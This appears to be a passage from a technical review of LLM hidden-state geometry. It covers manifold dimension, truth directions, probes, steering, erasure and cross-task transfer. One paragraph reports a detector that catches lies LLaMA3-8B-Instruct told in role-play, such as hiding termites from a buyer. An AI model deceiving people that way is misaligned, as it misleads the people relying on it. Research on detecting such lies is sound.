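Rejections affect only about one token in a thousand, though Robinson and colleagues describe them as frequent. An uncorrected test at the 0.001 level would reject about that many by chance. However, they say their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest p-value in each model, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, would be very unlikely among this many tokens if every neighbourhood were smooth. The looser assumption failed at no more than 19 tokens in any model, and at none in Pythia-6.9B.

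One genuine violation shows that the whole set isn't a smooth, gently curved surface. Most neighbourhoods could still be smooth, but the test can't confirm this, because failing to reject the null hypothesis isn't evidence that it's true. The variation in dimension is perhaps better evidence against a single surface. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at the smaller radii the middle half of GPT-2's tokens had estimates ranging from 20 to 531. In Llemma-7B, at least half the tokens had an estimate of 4,096, the full width of the space, so there was no low-dimensional structure around them at that scale.

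A rejection can also mean that the surface bends sharply without breaking. The test is valid only for radii below the surface's reach, the distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on it. Reach is hard to estimate, and Robinson and colleagues set it by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

They did not test the hidden states of later layers, but they prove that irregularities among the embeddings persist into the output of a "generic" transformer if the output is long enough relative to the dimension of the embeddings and fits within the context window. Using the dimensions estimated at smaller radii, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet these conditions, while GPT-2 and Llemma-7B do not. "Generic" allows exceptions, and trained weights are far from a random choice, so trained models could be among them. The theorem gives a reason to suspect irregularities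 in *M*, but confirming them would require measurement.

### Paths through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks and ran them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per hidden state. They tracked the last token's state after every layer and found that the paths of different chunks stayed close together.

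Sarfati and colleagues counted the dimensions that mattered by finding the directions that accounted for most of the hidden states' size and spread at each layer. They kept only the leading directions after every layer and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the originals. With 256 directions, the two sets of probabilities diverged about 10% as much as those for unrelated inputs. The leading directions also rotated slightly from layer to layer, and they conclude that the states' paths through the layers follow a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions.

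The curvature in this argument comes from the rotation between layers. Within any one layer, the 256 directions span a flat subspace. Because *M* belongs to a single layer, the experiment supports a low-dimensional description of *M* but doesn't show that it is curved.

Estimates of 256 and about 20 dimensions need not conflict, because the first counts straight axes and the second counts dimensions along the manifold itself. The handrail of a spiral staircase, for example, is one-dimensional, but it takes three straight axes to contain it. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) divides the number of axes that hold 95% of the variance by the Levina-Bickel estimate of intrinsic dimension, and treats the ratio as a measure of how tangled a set of states is. The choice of count affects how much of an error should be parallel by chance. In GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions, a random error would have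 an expected parallel share of 2% for a 20-dimensional tangent space and 25% for a 256-dimensional subspace.

Sarfati and colleagues also fed the model random tokens. The paths stayed close to those of ordinary text, but a linear classifier could separate the two groups at every layer, and the researchers infer that the groups lie on two distinct but adjacent manifolds. The evidence doesn't establish this, since a linear boundary can also divide a single connected surface, as a truth probe's boundary may do. In an untrained copy of the model, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, so the bundle's shape comes from training. The same pattern of rotation and stretching between layers appeared in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3.2 models, although all but Llama 2 departed from it at the last layer.

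### Circles, lines and a sphere

Curvature within a layer is easier to find for individual concepts. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models short texts about three people, each with a date, time or duration. The models had to answer a question such as who was the oldest. The researchers then tested candidate shapes for the hidden states. To test a circle, for example, they placed the dates of the year around one and computed the distance *dᵢⱼ* between each pair. They looked for a linear projection *W* of the hidden states into three dimensions that reproduced these distances, and scored it on held-out examples by its stress:

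*S* = Σ (|*Whᵢ* − *Whⱼ*| − *dᵢⱼ*)² / Σ *dᵢⱼ*²

Zero stress means a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues report −log *S*, so higher values are better.

They compared lines, circles, semicircles and clusters in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. A circle fitted dates best in nearly every model. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, and 20th-century historical events usually fitted a semicircle. A sheet laid out by both duration and starting date scored between 2.2 and 2.6 in three models, against about 0.5 with randomised labels, so the method doesn't find the requested shape in just any data. For cities, a sphere beat a plane and a cylinder in all three models tested, but the margins were small. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the sphere scored 2.29 and the runner-up, based on distances along the globe, 2.12.

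The model also appears to use these shapes. When Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the hidden state of a date in only the two dimensions their method had picked out, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered less accurately. Similar noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

Each of these shapes is a feature manifold, the surface for one concept, and is different from *M* and the accurate set *T*. Each shape describes the states in only three selected directions out of thousands. The method can only rank shapes that the researcher supplies, and the best shape can change with the question. For example, the same dates formed a circle when the model had to find the oldest person and clusters when it had to find the one born in a given season.

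A clean shape doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The circle of dates scored 3.27 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2.50 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but Qwen answered only 36% of the date questions correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three names, while Llama answered 81% correctly. Among the three models that beat chance, better fits were associated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51).

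### Distance from a surface known only by samples

A finite sample of states gives only an estimate of how far a state is from *M*. *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (McKenzie, 2026) works out the errors this causes. The paper is about neural activity in brains, but its tests use simulated surfaces such as spheres and tori, not brain recordings or language models, so the geometry applies to hidden states but the size of the errors may differ.

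The method finds the test state's *m* nearest neighbours in the reference sample. It uses their average position, the centroid, to approximate the nearest point on the surface, and the *k* directions in which they vary most to approximate the tangent space. It then splits the displacement from the centroid to the test state into parallel and perpendicular components. Because the centroid moves along the surface with the test state, the method misses most of an error's parallel component, just as projection to the nearest point does.

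Curvature biases the result because the average of several points on a curved surface is usually off the surface. The average of a few neighbouring points on the rim of a wheel, for example, lies inside the rim. For a sphere of radius *R*, the centroid lies about ℓ²/2*R* inside the surface, where ℓ is the typical distance of the neighbours from the middle of their patch. If *n* reference points cover an ordinary two-dimensional sphere evenly, this becomes

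bias ≈ (*m* + 1)*R*/*n*

On a sphere of radius 1, with 20 neighbours and 1,000 reference points, the bias makes a test state exactly on the sphere appear to be 0.021 away from it. Halving the number of reference points would double the bias. The bias depends on the curvature averaged over all tangent directions, so it nearly disappears at a saddle point, where opposite curvatures cancel.

Sparse sampling is a much bigger problem on high-dimensional surfaces. In McKenzie's analysis, ℓ shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −1/*k*, so the bias shrinks as *n* to the power −2/*k*. Halving the bias takes twice as many points on a two-dimensional surface but about a thousand times as many (2¹⁰) on a 20-dimensional one. A state for an accurate but unusual sentence could therefore appear to be off *M* only because the sample contains few states near it. Calibrating the threshold on saved states,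 as in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, accounts for the typical bias but not for differences between dense and sparse regions. Using fewer neighbours also reduces the bias, but it makes the centroid less stable on surfaces of more than two dimensions.

The method also needs a value for *k*, the number of tangent directions. If *k* is too low, some movement along the surface counts as perpendicular. If it is too high, the estimated tangent space includes perpendicular directions. These extra directions have little effect if they are random. In 4,096 dimensions, setting *k* to 30 when the true value is 20 would hide about 0.25% of a perpendicular displacement's squared length. But when noise is low, the first extra direction tends to be the one in which the surface bends, and the method then misses displacements in that direction.

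Estimates of the tangent space can also be wrong when two sheets are close together compared with the size of the neighbourhood, because the neighbours then come from both sheets and the estimate matches neither. McKenzie found that this error can look like a real departure from the surface. If the true and false sheets in the two-sheet model of truth were this close, measuring distance from *T* would require a reference sample with truth labels, so that the neighbours came only from the true sheet.

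### One surface or several pieces

There is good evidence that hidden states have low-dimensional structure, but only at the distances at which researchers sample them. The evidence that they lie on a single smooth surface is much weaker. Token embeddings probably don't form one, and none of the experiments above tested the hidden states of later layers for breaks or changes in dimension.

*M* could instead consist of several pieces. Schulte and Rügamer point to earlier evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. Hidden states may also lie on separate pieces, such as one for prose and another for computer code, but this remains a conjecture. If it is right, the tangent space and the chance baseline for the parallel share would both have to come from the piece that contains *h\**.

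## How many dimensions separate true from false

A few directions may be enough to separate the true states in *M* from the false ones, whatever the overall shape of *M*. Published counts range from one to eight, partly because the studies used different sentences and partly because they counted different things.

### One direction, with exceptions

Marks and Tegmark first subtracted each dataset's average hidden state from its individual states, then plotted the results along the top two principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. Finding these directions requires no truth labels, yet in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B the true statements were visibly separate from the false ones. The templated datasets made the separation easier to see, because little besides truth varies within each.

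The separating direction sometimes changed with the wording. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in LLaMA-2-70B both kinds separated in the same direction. Plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, at right angles by layer 12, and in the same direction in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the states may also encode a feature such as how closely two words are associated. Close association correlates with truth in plain statements such as "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in negated ones such as "Beijing is not in China". Training a probe on both kinds of statement reduces the influence of such a feature.

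Marks and Tegmark prefer to define the truth direction as the average true state minus the average false one, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, rather than take it from logistic regression. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training set, they score each statement's state *h* as θᵀΣ⁻¹*h*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the states vary for reasons other than truth.

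These probes picked up more than the template they were trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly labelled over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, adding θ to the states at the end of each false statement. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85. In the reverse test, subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97. The direction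 from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so classification accuracy is a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

A direction derived from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, a result Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. Truth and probability are strongly correlated for the Spanish statements, so part of the effect may come from probability. Marks and Tegmark's statements are also too uncontroversial to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

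### A second direction for negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They approximate the hidden state of a statement in dataset *i* as

*h* ≈ μᵢ + *yg* + *ypq*

Here μᵢ is the dataset's average state. As in the two-sheet model, *y* is the truth value and *g* is the general truth direction. The new terms are *p*, which is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and *q*, a truth direction that reverses under negation. Ordinary least squares gives both *g* and *q*.

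Under this formula, the average true state minus the average false state is 2(*g* + *q*) for affirmative statements and 2(*g* − *q*) for negated ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements alone learns roughly *g* + *q*. How well it separates negated statements depends on the product

(*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = |*g*|² − |*q*|²

If *g* and *q* have the same length, the product is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If *q* is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones.

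In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found such a reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415, which means that *q* was longer than *g*. The general direction *g* still had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements.

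Bürger and colleagues likewise found that *g* alone separates true from false for both kinds of statement, with an AUC of 0.98 in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. A detector therefore needs only one coordinate, provided its training data include negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues looked for further dimensions by averaging the true states and the false states of each dataset and computing the principal components of the averages. With affirmative statements only, one component accounted for about 60% of the variance. When they included negated statements, the first two components accounted for more than 60% and matched *g* and *q* almost exactly. Neither statements with "and" or "or" nor German translations produced a significant third component.

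Averaging inflates these percentages. In the original states, *g* and *q* account for only about 10% of the variance. There were also only six topics, and subtracting a dataset's average makes its true and false averages exact opposites, so the affirmative averages could span at most six dimensions.

Some truth-related structure remained outside the plane of *g* and *q*. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a linear classifier could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. They conclude only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

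They also trained a detector on simple statements and tested it on lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct told in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer. The detector used *g* and a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression on the full states.

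### Peaks between two and eight dimensions

Cho and colleagues measured how many directions improve a detector of correct answers. The later version of their paper covers 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. The first version covered nine models and gave different figures.

They chose directions with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction with the greatest covariance with the correctness labels, then the next such direction, and so on. They projected the states onto the first *k* directions, trained a linear probe on the *k* coordinates and tested it on new TruthfulQA questions.

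| Model | AUC, 1 dimension | Best AUC | Dimensions at best | AUC, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 3 | 0.621 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.747 | 0.790 | 3 | 0.676 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.750 | 0.791 | 3 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.895 | 4 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.873 | 8 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 | 3 | 0.751 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.919 | 5 | 0.881 |
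| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.896 | 5 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.902 | 5 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 2 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 2 | 0.939 |

Cho and colleagues infer from the decline after each peak that the signal is concentrated in a few directions. If it were spread over many, they argue, adding directions would not hurt performance. But the decline also depends on the number of labels. PLS chooses directions that fit the training labels, and with enough directions it starts to fit noise in the sample. For GPT-2, the standard deviation across test folds grew from 0.003 at one dimension to 0.034 at 32. The decline shows that later directions hurt performance more than they help at this sample size, but they may still contain some information about correctness.

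The exact peaks are uncertain too. For Qwen2-7B, the AUC was 0.892 with three dimensions, 0.896 with five and 0.890 with eight, and these differences are smaller than the standard deviations of 0.010 to 0.015. In a separate sweep of the same model, the peak was at 12 dimensions for TruthfulQA, three for SciQ's science questions, five for FEVER's fact-checking claims and two for CommonsenseQA.

With only two labels, the first PLS direction is the difference between the class averages. This direction alone comes within 0.02 to 0.07 of the best AUC in every model. A linear probe in an eight-dimensional subspace combines its eight inputs into a single score, so it still ranks the states along one line. The extra dimensions let it tilt that line away from variation unrelated to correctness, much as Marks and Tegmark's covariance correction does. A peak at five dimensions therefore doesn't mean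 that correctness has five separate components. Cho and colleagues leave open what the individual directions encode and do not address negation, the source of Bürger and colleagues' second dimension.

### Two averages and a shift between them

Within the selected subspace, a very simple rule is as good as a trained probe. Let *a* be the distance from a state to the average correct state and *b* its distance to the average incorrect state. Cho and colleagues' confidence score is

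confidence = e⁻ᵃ / (e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ)

A state at distance 2 from the correct average and 3 from the incorrect one scores 0.73. States equally far from both score 0.5, and they form a flat boundary halfway between the averages.

In eight dimensions, this two-average rule came within 0.02 AUC of a linear probe in all nine models that Cho and colleagues compared. They conclude that correct and incorrect states differ mainly by a mean shift, meaning that the two classes form clouds of similar shape with different centres. Methods that also model the shapes of the clouds did only slightly better. For Qwen2-7B, the rule had an AUC of 0.913, and a classifier with a separate covariance matrix for each class had 0.921.

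Giving each class two or three averages instead of one reduced the AUC to 0.886 and 0.897, respectively. Cho and colleagues take this as direct evidence that each class forms a single cluster, but the evidence is weak because the scores varied by about 0.04 between folds.

The rule needs few labels because averages are easy to estimate. On Qwen2-7B, its AUC was 0.78 with 25 labelled answers, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. The trained probe's AUC with 400 was 0.89.

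Cho and colleagues also found the mean shift without PLS, when they rescaled every coordinate to have the same variance and measured distances in the full space. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across nine models. Without rescaling, GPT-2's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although the AUCs of the four other models with both figures changed by less than 0.02. The rule relies on distances, so it can fail under an unsuitable metric.

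The probe probably detects more than superficial features. A probe that used only answer length had an AUC of 0.54. Probes trained on the original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on rephrased answers to new questions, although the rephrasing only added openings such as "The answer is" or "Simply put".

### The surrounding surface and detection without labels

Cho and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the correct and incorrect states together. It fell from 20–55 in the early layers to 8–12 at the layer where the probe worked best. Across models and layers, a lower intrinsic dimension went with a higher AUC, but it accounted for only 18% of the variation in AUC.

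They describe the two- to eight-dimensional subspace as lying inside this 8- to 12-dimensional surface. This comparison mixes a count of straight axes with a count of coordinates along a surface. They didn't test whether the selected directions are tangent to *M*, so the shift from incorrect to correct answers could be parallel to *M*, perpendicular to it, or a mixture of both.

Their tests of label-free features give some indirect evidence. In GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, they tried to detect incorrect answers from five properties that can be computed without knowing which answers are correct:

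- the length of the hidden state
- the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and reconstructs it
- how isolated the state is compared with its neighbours
- its distance from the nearest cluster of states
- the local intrinsic dimension

The AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.62, compared with 0.76 to 0.89 for the best supervised method. Reconstruction error and isolation, which roughly measure distance from *M*, scored only 0.52 to 0.57. In these models, a misconception produces a state about as typical as the right answer does, which suggests that both states are on or near *M*. A small autoencoder may describe *M* poorly, though, so the features could miss a small departure from it.

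### What steering, erasure and swapping establish

Steering was one of three kinds of intervention that Cho and colleagues used. They learned a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and added multiples of it to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while the model answered the other 617. Without steering, 56% of its answers were wrong. The strongest push towards "incorrect" raised this to 61%, and the strongest push towards "correct" lowered it to 52%, a swing of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction produced a swing of 0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the learned one produced a swing of 0.3. Both of these swings had the opposite sign, and neither was statistically significant.

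Across six models, the learned direction changed error rates by 2.8 to 10.0 points. The control directions had larger effects in some models than in others. In Gemma-2-2B, the learned direction reduced errors by 2.8 points from one extreme to the other, while the direction at right angles increased them by 4.5. Scoring was also crude, since an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the reference correct answers than with the incorrect ones. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the learned direction influences what models write, but it can't show how many other directions do too.

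Erasure removes information from the states instead. After a method called RLACE removed the direction that predicts correctness, the detector's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues say this shows the direction is necessary for detection. It doesn't show that the model needs the direction to answer questions. It also doesn't show how many dimensions separate true from false, because removing one well-chosen direction is enough in theory to defeat any linear detector of a yes-or-no property.

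Another erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. After 32 removals, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. A probe's direction can differ from the direction between the class averages, so each removal probably left some of the gap between those averages.

Of these methods, only distributed alignment search varies the number of dimensions. It learns *k* directions and swaps the coordinates along them between a state for a correct answer and a state for an incorrect one. Training adjusts the directions so that the swap reverses the predicted correctness. In five models, the best value of *k* was between one and five, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the causal effect occupies at most five dimensions.

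This test applies a classifier to saved states without running the language model. The limit of five therefore describes what changes the classifier's predictions, and the model's answers may depend on something else. Even for the classifier, one dimension was nearly enough, with an AUC within about 0.01 of the best in every model.

### New datasets and the model's own answers

A direction that separates true from false answers in one dataset may fail on another. Cho and colleagues' probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. On HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they usually ranked hallucinated answers as more truthful than correct ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost at right angles, with an absolute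 cosine similarity of 0.08.

In five instruction-tuned models, training on several datasets together raised the average AUC on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. They are smaller than the other five and not instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

Cho and colleagues also compared their probes with detectors that use only the model's output. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. On TruthfulQA, these methods and the entropy of the next-token probabilities had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64 in four models, while the probes had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94. TruthfulQA is hard for output-based methods because a model may confidently repeat popular misconceptions.

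The advantage disappeared on more ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had AUCs of 0.95 on SciQ, 0.93 on FEVER and 0.93 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.97, 0.96 and 0.91 for the two-average rule. P(True) also used no labelled examples, whereas the two-average rule was fitted to each dataset.

Nearly all of these results come from teacher forcing. Cho and colleagues tried free-form answers from Qwen2-7B, but their two automatic judges often disagreed about which answers were correct, so they reported no AUC. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a program can check the chosen letter. On CommonsenseQA, the detector's AUC was 0.957 for prepared answers and 0.688 for the model's own choices. This drop suggests that correct and incorrect answers are much less cleanly separated when the model makes its own mistakes.

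### Knowledge and the mix of facts

The number of useful directions may also depend on whether a model knows the facts. Vicidomini studied this in 14 models of up to about three billion parameters, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair, then found the direction in which these differences were largest. Reversing a subtraction doesn't change this direction, so the method needs truth labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true".

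The apparent number of dimensions depends on which token's hidden state is read. Vicidomini used the full stop, which is identical in the true and false sentences. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that differs, and the average AUC gap between the single axis and a full probe fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost one-dimensional because the axis reflected the identity of the last word. Cho and colleagues read the last token of each answer, and their GPT-2 detectors already had AUCs of about 0.6 at the earliest depth they report, so some of their signal may come from the words themselves.

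With the full stop in place, Vicidomini compared the axis with a full linear probe on three sets of facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. CounterFact is a collection of simple factual claims, many of them obscure, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts.

| Facts | Pairs | AUC, single axis | AUC, full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
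| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth is concentrated in one direction when a model has learned the facts and more spread out when it hasn't. The first two rows give little support for this, because the gap grows by only 0.011 and there are just 45 pairs of common facts. They do show that both detectors perform worse on obscure facts. The mixed set has a much larger gap, which suggests that different kinds of material have different truth directions and that one axis can't fit them all well.

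The comparison across models is also inconclusive. Vicidomini reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of facts the model can complete rises. The two Llama models fit this pattern, with a gap of 0.141 at 36% and 0.118 at 42%. In the Granite family, however, the gap grew from 0.144 to 0.150 as the share rose from 26% to 34%. The instruction-tuned Gemma model completed slightly fewer facts than the base model but had a smaller gap, 0.007 compared with 0.098. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the gap and the share of facts completed is about −0.08, although Vicidomini warns against comparing families because their tokenisers and completion styles differ.

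### Why training might produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text without labels that mark sentences as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes that a truth direction helps with this prediction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then assign a higher probability to another.

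The paper supports this assumption with a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance predicts. The evidence is indirect because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, and an accurate article can contain many of them.

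The toy model learns from sequences of two questions and answers, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Once the model has memorised the capitals, it can predict the second answer better if it has checked the first. Suppose there are very many possible answers. A model that ignores the first answer has to give Tokyo a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first answer can be certain of Tokyo after "France, Paris" and spread its probability over all the answers after "France, Rome". Its average loss is lower by

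−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

With logarithms to base 2, the gain is one bit per prediction when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model checks the first answer by cancellation. Its single attention layer averages information from the tokens so far. In a simplified version with all coefficients equal to one, "France" contributes the vector for Paris as an answer and subtracts the vector for France. "Paris" does the opposite, contributing the vector for France and subtracting the one for Paris. The result depends on whether the two match:

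- "France, Paris" gives (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
- "France, Rome" gives (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), which has length 2 if the four vectors have length one and are at right angles

The false pair therefore leaves a longer state vector, but a linear probe can't yet detect the difference. The leftover vectors point in different directions for different countries, so no single direction separates true from false.

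Layer normalisation, which rescales each state to a fixed length, turns the difference in length into a difference along one direction. Suppose every state also has a shared component of length 1, at right angles to the leftovers. True states then have length 1, and false ones have length √5, or about 2.24. Dividing each state by its length leaves the shared component at 1 for true states but reduces it to about 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them with a threshold on that component. The paper proves that, in its construction, the true and false states after the first answer are linearly separable only with normalisation.

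Normalisation also changes the next prediction. After "France, Paris, Japan", the state is short, so rescaling leaves a strong Tokyo component and the model predicts Tokyo confidently. After "France, Rome, Japan", the leftover vectors make the state longer, so rescaling weakens the Tokyo component. The leftover vector for Paris also gives Paris the same score as Tokyo.

When the researchers trained all the weights of a one-layer model with ρ = 0.99, it memorised the answers within 1,000 batches. Linear separation appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches. Small transformers trained on natural-language statements from CounterFact followed the same sequence.

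Llama-3-8B behaves partly as the hypothesis predicts. The correct last word of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers added three times the difference between the average true and false states at layer 11, the probability of the correct word tended to recover. False sentences would also affect a model that only continues patterns in its context, so the first result doesn't establish the mechanism.

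Attention does the checking in the toy model. This agrees with Vicidomini's results, in which the output of attention at the most readable layer separated true from false better than the output of the feed-forward network in all 14 models. False states in the toy model are also longer before normalisation, but Cho and colleagues' results raise doubts about this, since the length of the hidden state gave AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.62.

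The toy model equates truth with frequency, so it would also store a popular misconception as a fact. Yet Cho and colleagues' probes separated misconceptions from correct answers with AUCs above 0.9 in most models. Either those models encode more than frequency, or the probes partly rely on other differences between TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers, such as how cautiously they are worded.

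## Whether different kinds of truth share one structure

A truth direction found in sentences about cities may not separate true from false sentences about medicine, arithmetic or fiction. If it does, the accurate set *T* could be one surface with a single direction leading from truth to falsehood. If each subject has its own direction, *T* is closer to a collection of pieces, and the perpendicular component of an error depends on which piece the question belongs to.

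### Transfer, angle and erasure

The simplest test is transfer, which means training a probe on one dataset and scoring it on another. A low score can mean that the two datasets have different truth directions, or that the states in the second dataset contain little information about truth in any direction. Training another probe on the second dataset helps distinguish these two cases.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can already achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is then

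share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several studies, a task whose floor and ceiling he could compute exactly. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered a 78% share before the change and 82% after, so the states had not become less informative relative to what the data allowed. For truth probes, the floor matters too, because the wording of true and false sentences may differ in the same way in both datasets.

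The angle test compares the weights of two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 0.017 for the 3,584-dimensional states of Qwen 2.5 7B.

In the erasure test, the researcher removes the directions that predict truth in one dataset and checks whether truth in another can still be predicted. If it can, predicting truth in the second dataset doesn't depend on the removed directions alone.

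### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared probes for seven datasets. These cover general knowledge (NQ and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and longer mathematical word problems (GSM8K). Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote their own answers, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The main results come from Qwen's last layer, at the token that ends the answer.

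Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall, but mostly failed to transfer between those tasks and biology or mathematics. The cosine between probe directions followed a similar pattern. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ and below 0.5 for most other pairs. Azizian and colleagues call these lower values "near-orthogonal", but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and about 30 times the standard deviation for random directions. Across pairs, the cosine correlated with transfer performance at 0.59, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

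They also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of their non-zero coordinates, while most pairs shared less than 15%. This overlap is weaker evidence than the angles, because when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe may use any of them.

Training on six tasks did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. Neither did combining the six separate probe directions, or replacing the linear probe with 16 small networks and a gate that chose among them. Azizian and colleagues wanted probes to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average. The most cautious calibration method reduced this to 9%, but also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

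When the training data included all seven tasks, one linear probe performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised ones. Adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well. If each task's states vary mainly along that task's own direction, the other six probes contribute little to the total score, and the sum can classify every task even if the tasks share no direction. A jointly trained probe could therefore succeed by using either a shared direction or several local ones added together. Either explanation could also account for the results of Cho and colleagues' probes, whose near-chance transfer improved after joint training.

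*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even smaller cosines. It compared directions from ARC-Challenge (school science questions), MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. Marín also describes different domains as nearly orthogonal, though in sentence embeddings rather than hidden states.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

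In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe trained on one dataset fails on another, because the probe may not have found that direction. They propose that the same space contains general directions, directions shared by a few domains and directions specific to one domain.

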